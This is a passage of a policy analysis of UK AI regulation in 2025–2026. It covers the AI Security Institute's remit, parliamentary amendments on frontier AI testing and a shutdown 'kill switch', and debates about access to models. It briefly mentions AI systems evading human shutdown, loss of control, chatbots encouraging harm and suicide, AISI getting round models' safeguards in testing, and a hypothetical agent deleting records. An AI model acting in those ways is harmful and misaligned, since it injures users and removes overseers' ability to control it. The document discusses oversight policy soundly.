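Ministers did withdraw on the biased hiring system. The 2023 paper had listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination as things to test for, but it concerned the most advanced AI, so it probably wouldn't have covered a simple program for sifting CVs. Kyle argued that scientists shouldn't decide what counts as bias. He was partly right, because people disagree about what fair treatment requires. But a scientist can measure how often a model rejects equally qualified women without deciding what the government should do about it. In the January debate, a Conservative peer accepted that AISI's work was scientific and proposed that ethicists, philosophers and social scientists settle the moral questions separately, as Mary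 Warnock's inquiry into embryo research did in the 1980s. Kyle proposed no equivalent. On bias, Lord Leong said that equality and data protection law already apply when AI helps decide who gets a job. Those laws give rejected applicants some protection, but they don't identify which models are biased.

It is hardest to tell whether the institute's new remit covers harm from chatbots. The 2023 remit included "psychological impacts", and in the same paper the Conservatives mentioned chatbots that had encouraged harmful actions. Kyle neither kept the subject nor expressly excluded it. Such harm usually involves no criminal and affects one person at a time, so it fits badly with his description of the institute's work as "serious AI risks with security implications". Peers clearly thought it mattered, and one spoke of young people who had taken their own lives after forming attachments to AI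 systems. Lord Leong said that the technology secretary had urged Ofcom, the communications regulator, to use its powers to make chatbots covered by the Online Safety Act safe for children. This does not obviously help a depressed adult, and it leaves out any chatbot that the Act doesn't cover. Mental health is the strongest item on Lord Clement-Jones's list, and "reputational" risk is the weakest, since he did not explain whose reputation he meant and a public institute has little reason to protect a company's.

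### Whether the institute retreated

Critics raised different concerns in February 2025. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, was "deeply concerned" that ministers had cut bias from the remit, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute in New York, welcomed signs that AISI might examine the use of frontier models in defence, but feared that such systems would pass superficial checks before they were ready. She also wanted evaluators kept separate from industry partnerships. Kyle had announced the new name and an agreement with Anthropic, one of the companies whose models AISI tests, in the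 same press release.

Ministers usually answer critics by citing the number of models tested, which had passed 30 by late 2025. This is a weak reply, because an institute could test 30 models only for whether they help with weapons. The alignment project is better evidence that AISI still works on safety. Lord Leong said it would distribute up to £15 million for research on keeping advanced systems controllable and making them follow human instructions. This is safety research in the strict sense, since it addresses risks that don't require an attacker, and a branch of the security services would have little reason to fund it.

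Later evidence also suggests that AISI still works on safety. In January 2026 a minister told the Lords that AISI was tracking capabilities that "would test the limits of human control", as Westminster Brief records. In June AISI released a test of whether AI systems disclose what they are when users ask, under the research heading "Human Influence", so it has kept some interest in how AI affects ordinary users. That month it also published a joint statement with Germany on "advanced AI safety and security". The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) says the new name reflects a "broader mandate" covering both safety and security. The entry misdates the renaming by a month and is wrong that the mandate broadened, but it shows that an outside observer could still see AISI as a safety institute in 2026.

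Lord Clement-Jones has relied on the institute's work too. On 16 June 2026 he used its new name without complaint when he told the Lords that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models before their launch, according to Westminster Brief's *Lord Clement-Jones*.

AISI still works on accidents and loss of control, despite fears that it would stop. Birtwistle's complaint is still valid, because the government announced that the institute would not focus on bias, and supporting new remedies for discrimination, as the Fairness Innovation Challenge does, is different from testing frontier models for it.

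The renaming came up again on 26 March 2026, when Lord Clement-Jones's party colleague Earl Russell said ministers had "conspicuously rebranded" the institute while shifting their language from safety to growth. According to Hansard (2026), he was asking about the AI growth lab, a planned scheme for relaxing regulations so that companies can try out AI products. The title of the 2025 press release gives his charge some support, since it describes tackling security risks as a way to "unleash growth". Russell asked why, if ministers really were protecting safety, they were so reluctant to put safety duties into an AI bill. Baroness Lloyd answered that the lab would have robust safeguards, but did not mention the name or the bill.

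## Binding duties or voluntary cooperation: what he wants in law

Earl Russell wanted safety duties in an AI bill, and much of his party's argument with ministers is about who those duties should apply to. Suppose a bank builds a customer service chatbot on an American company's frontier model, and the chatbot starts giving ruinous advice. If Britain regulates AI at the point of use, the financial regulator deals with the bank, not the company that trained the model. Regulating developers would give that company duties of its own, which might include having the model tested before any bank could buy it.

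There is a decent case for regulating how AI models are used. The same model can write birthday poems and screen job applicants, and only the second use raises questions of equality law. A minister told peers on 16 June 2026 that sector regulators were "best placed to know" the risks in their fields, according to Westminster Brief. But regulating use works badly when the danger lies in the model itself. A gang that uses a model to break into a hospital's computers has no sector regulator, and the hospital may never have chosen to use the model.

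In the debate of 8 January 2026, Lord Leong said the government believed that "most AI should be regulated at the point of use". Lord Clement-Jones later interrupted to ask whether this was "giving a free pass to general AI developers". According to Hansard, Lord Leong replied that ministers had to be careful about which level of AI they regulated, since the levels included infrastructure, data and models. He said they were working with "the community" to find out what was best before proposing a solution.

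The reply was candid, but Labour had already chosen a level in 2024, when it promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. Lord Leong's phrase "most AI" allowed for such a law, and he could have said so.

"Free pass" is a slight exaggeration, because developers have to obey data protection law and copyright owners can sue them. But the Joint Committee on Human Rights agreed with Lord Clement-Jones on the main point eight months later. After ten hearings, it concluded that large technology companies had "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to deployers of their systems, who are often less powerful and badly placed to spot the risks. It wanted responsibility to fall on whoever is best able to prevent the harm. In the bank's case, that might be the bank or the developer, depending on what went wrong, so the principle supports regulating both.

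Lord Clement-Jones would presumably accept that, because his private member's bill of September 2024 regulated use. Its duties fell on public bodies that use algorithms, such as a council assessing benefit claims, and the software could be quite simple, so it wasn't a frontier AI bill.

### The duties he would put in law

In his January speech, Lord Clement-Jones asked for "binding legislation with clear mandates, not advisory powers". AISI has only advisory powers. It can tell a company that a model is dangerous, but the company can release it anyway. He thought standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) would be a good basis for the law, and mentioned risk management, ethical design, testing, training, monitoring and transparency. Companies generally adopt ISO standards by choice, unless a law or a customer requires them.

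One of his amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would give legal effect to a voluntary standard (UK Parliament, *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee*, 2026). An organisation that met ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for managing information security, would be presumed to have met the matching duty in the bill. A regulator with reasonable grounds for doubt could rebut the presumption. Companies would know in advance what the law expected, and many already hold the certificate.

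This would work less well for frontier models. A management standard can show that a company has sensible procedures, but not that a particular model won't help somebody attack a power station. Standards also take years to agree, while the leading companies release several models a year. ISO standards could form part of a frontier AI law, but somebody would still have to test the models.

Another amendment, which Lord Clement-Jones had tabled by 26 August 2026, would give that job to AISI. It appears in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) and would require the secretary of state to ensure that AISI could set safety standards for certain frontier systems, inspect the systems and their developers, and order a company to fix, restrict or suspend a system that fell short. AISI could use these powers only where a system's capabilities posed a material risk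 to the computer networks behind essential activities. Ministers would define "frontier AI system" in regulations, based on the computing power used in training, capabilities or other criteria.

That is closer to a frontier AI bill than anything the government has published. It also settles whether AISI could hold back a model after a bad result, which Peter Kyle left open. The main weakness is the scope. Amendments in the Lords have to be relevant to the bill they would change, and this bill is about cyber security, so the clause would cover a model that could bring down the electricity grid but probably not one that helped someone make a pathogen.

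He also signed a stricter clause by Baroness Kidron. It would apply to AI products that count as "relevant digital services", a category in existing cyber security regulations. They proposed a separate amendment to find out whether AI models belonged in that category. Developers would have to show that a product could not cross certain "red lines", such as evading human shutdown or helping hostile states develop weapons for attacks on infrastructure. AISI would have to approve each product before anyone could offer it in Britain. This amounts to licensing, and the test may be impossible to pass, because testers can't prove that a model could never do something, even if it didn't do it in a thousand attempts. AISI's own clause, with standards that it could revise, is more workable.

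Both clauses are based on the view that voluntary cooperation isn't enough. In January he said that voluntary approaches "are failing", and by June that they had "clearly failed". The evidence is more mixed. AISI could find the weaknesses in Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos because the company gave it early access, which few organisations had. Peers heard on 16 June that Anthropic had released the product regardless. The minister did not dispute this, and said that the government had worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise companies on protecting themselves. Cooperation therefore allowed AISI to test the models but gave it no power to act on the results. A regulator might also have allowed the release, because testers find weaknesses in most models, but the decision would at least have been a public one.

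By the autumn, ministers themselves sounded less content with the arrangement. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to the Commons on 12 October, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government could not leave it to AI companies alone to judge how dangerous their products were. He also said that over the previous few weeks the government had been working with the developers and the American government "to retain access" for AISI to models before their release. It had succeeded, and AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but access that a government has to negotiate to keep is not secure.

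### The unratified convention

On 23 June 2026 Lord Clement-Jones asked again when Britain would ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention, which it had signed nearly two years earlier. He quoted the government's statement that "existing laws and measures will be enhanced" after ratification, and asked whether Britain should now champion binding international obligations. Baroness Lloyd gave no date. She called the convention "flexible" and said it created no new human rights obligations and let each country choose how to implement it, including through sector regulators, according to Westminster Brief.

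Her answer weakens both his case and her own. If the convention leaves so much to each country, ratifying it would not oblige Britain to pass a frontier AI law, so he should not expect it to do much to bring one about. But a treaty that requires so little should be easy to ratify, and she did not explain the delay.

### The kill switch

The most publicised amendment proposed an emergency power to shut AI down. Lord Clement-Jones tabled it with Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding of Winscombe, a Conservative, and its supporters called it a "vital safety net", Fadilpašić (2026) reported on 3 September in *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. The idea had come from the Commons. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, the campaign group worked with the Labour MP Alex Sobel on a power to shut down data centres in Britain, and more than ten MPs from several parties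 supported it. Under Sobel's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, the emergency had to involve an AI system that a data centre used or deployed. The Lords version also covered AI systems themselves if companies had made them available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services.

The clause would allow ministers to make regulations giving the secretary of state this power. The secretary of state could then order a shutdown on reasonable grounds for believing that an important computer network had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result was a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe and large-scale harm to human life. The power would apply whether the AI had acted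 on its own or on somebody's instructions.

This is a high threshold, and the clause has other safeguards. Within seven days the secretary of state would have to report to Parliament and seek a debate in each House. If officials closed premises or turned off systems to enforce the rules, the company could apply to the High Court, which could cancel the requirements or order compensation. Companies would also have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown and rehearse using it, and anyone who neglected these preparations could face up to two years in prison. Oddly, the clause does not expressly make it an offence to ignore the shutdown order, though ministers could probably deal with that in the regulations.

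The Cabinet Office rejected the proposal within about a week of the first reports. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) quotes the BBC's account, in which a spokesperson said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the country "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere". The BBC added that the amendment was unlikely to become law because the government opposed it.

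The Cabinet Office was right about the most extreme case. If a company in California lost control of a superintelligent system, turning off British data centres would do little to help anyone in Britain. It was also right about attackers abroad, who would use the model from where they were. Open-weight models are another difficulty, since anyone can download them and run them on their own machines, so there may be no company that could switch off all the copies.

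But the objection mostly fails in the case the clause describes best. Suppose thousands of British organisations use the same AI agent to run their networks, and a faulty update makes it start deleting records. Cutting off the service in Britain would stop most of the damage there, wherever the developer is based. The Cabinet Office's argument shows only that the power would be insufficient. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*, reported the more moderate criticism that Britain also needed to rely less on foreign technology.

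A better objection is that shutting down a data centre could itself cause a disaster. Westminster Brief reports that when the Lords first debated the bill on 14 July, the minister said data centres held everything from NHS patient records to financial systems. An order to close one would turn all of that off along with the AI, so the power over individual AI systems, which the Lords version added, is the more useful part of the clause.

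The government was also seeking a similar but narrower power. By late August Baroness Lloyd had tabled amendments on "vendor-related directions", which would let the secretary of state order providers of essential services to stop using any British or foreign supplier's goods or services that put national security at risk. The wording seems broad enough to cover an AI model, so ministers could tell a water company to disconnect one, but they could not order the developer to withdraw it from everyone. Here too, attackers could still use the model elsewhere, but ministers evidently did not think this made the power pointless.

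### The government's clause of October 2026

In the July debate, the Conservative front bench complained that AI did not appear to feature in the bill. Ministers moved closer to the critics' position in the autumn. On 23 September, Narayan (2026) told Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In his October statement, he said ministers were considering how the bill could deal with AI cyber attacks and loss of control, for example through near-miss reporting.

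Ministers tabled their own AI clause on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* said the clause was meant to establish how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent a repeat, with detailed rules and industry consultation to follow. Smith saw wide inspection powers in the clause, which is consistent with that purpose because investigating incidents requires access to the companies involved.

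The clause's inspection powers come close to what Lord Clement-Jones had proposed two months earlier. Neither account mentions the other parts of his AISI amendment, which were standards that a model would have to meet and a power to suspend one. The government's version would help officials find out what went wrong, while his would also let AISI intervene beforehand.

The two sides also differ on consultation. Lord Clement-Jones had tabled an amendment requiring an open public consultation, normally of at least eight weeks, before ministers used several of the bill's powers to make regulations. His position is slightly awkward because his own AI clauses would leave a great deal to regulations, including the definition of a frontier system. But it is reasonable to want ministers both to have wide powers and to consult before using them.

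### Would a law cost Britain access?

Jonathan Reynolds objected on 6 December that a legal step could lose Britain its access to frontier models, and his objection applies to all these proposals. According to Constantin (2026), in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*, he added that having rules with no one to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules.

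Britain could lose access if a company decided that the British market wasn't worth the trouble of complying. That seems unlikely if the law only required testing that the leading companies already accept. The EU puts legal duties on developers of general-purpose models, and the big American companies still sell there, although they have launched some products late. Britain is a smaller market, so it has less bargaining power. A company would be more likely to leave over a strict licensing law such as Baroness Kidron's than over a duty to submit to tests.

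The other possibility is that Washington would cut off Britain's access. It did so temporarily in June 2026, when the Trump administration gave Anthropic less than 90 minutes to make Fable and Mythos unavailable to non-Americans, according to a peer in the exchange of 16 June. Reynolds is right that access is fragile, but Britain had no frontier AI law at the time, so going without one didn't protect its access.

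His most convincing point concerns AISI, which sees models early because companies trust it. Officials fear that a new regulator would end that. Lord Clement-Jones's amendment would increase the risk by giving AISI itself the power to suspend a product, since a company might hesitate to show an unfinished model to the body that could ban it. A separate regulator might help, but officials feared a new regulator of any kind.

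Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. A law could ban anyone from offering a frontier model to British customers until AISI has tested it, and a foreign company would then have to cooperate or stay out. That would guarantee a test before the British launch, but not before the American one. AISI often gets to test models before their American launch now, and that matters more if the danger can cross borders. A badly designed law could replace early voluntary access with later compulsory access, which is probably the best reason to be careful.

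Reynolds also claimed that no single country could pass such a law. Taken literally, that is wrong, because South Korea has passed an AI law, as Lord Clement-Jones had pointed out in January. Reynolds probably meant that one country's law would not achieve much. His position is still hard to reconcile with the clause his own government had tabled seven weeks earlier. If a legal power to inspect and test foreign AI companies would endanger access, ministers were already taking that risk by proposing one.

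Two parliamentary committees had meanwhile backed legislation. One of them, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, called in September for a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. That bill would be much broader than the one Labour promised.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, bears more directly on frontier models. Seven of the committee's eleven members, including Byrne, are Labour MPs. The committee praised AISI but found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the company and the state disagree about safety. It identified ten gaps, including the lack of legal powers to access models and to halt their deployment. Lord Clement-Jones's AISI amendment would partly fill both of these, but his AI amendments to the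 cyber bill had not covered others, such as protection for whistleblowers.

The committee noted that British law has limits because American and Chinese firms, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the advanced models, and because open-weight models are difficult to control once released. It concluded that Britain might need both domestic legislation and an international convention.

Andy Burnham, by contrast, wants international principles first and a British law afterwards. If the main countries adopt the same rules, a company gains nothing by avoiding Britain. But agreeing on them would take time. When Burnham answered Byrne's questions on 30 November, he read out a letter in which AISI warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.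 Britain does not take over the G20 presidency until 2027, and even then the United States and China may not agree to anything binding. Burnham could start with the Council of Europe convention, which Britain has already signed.
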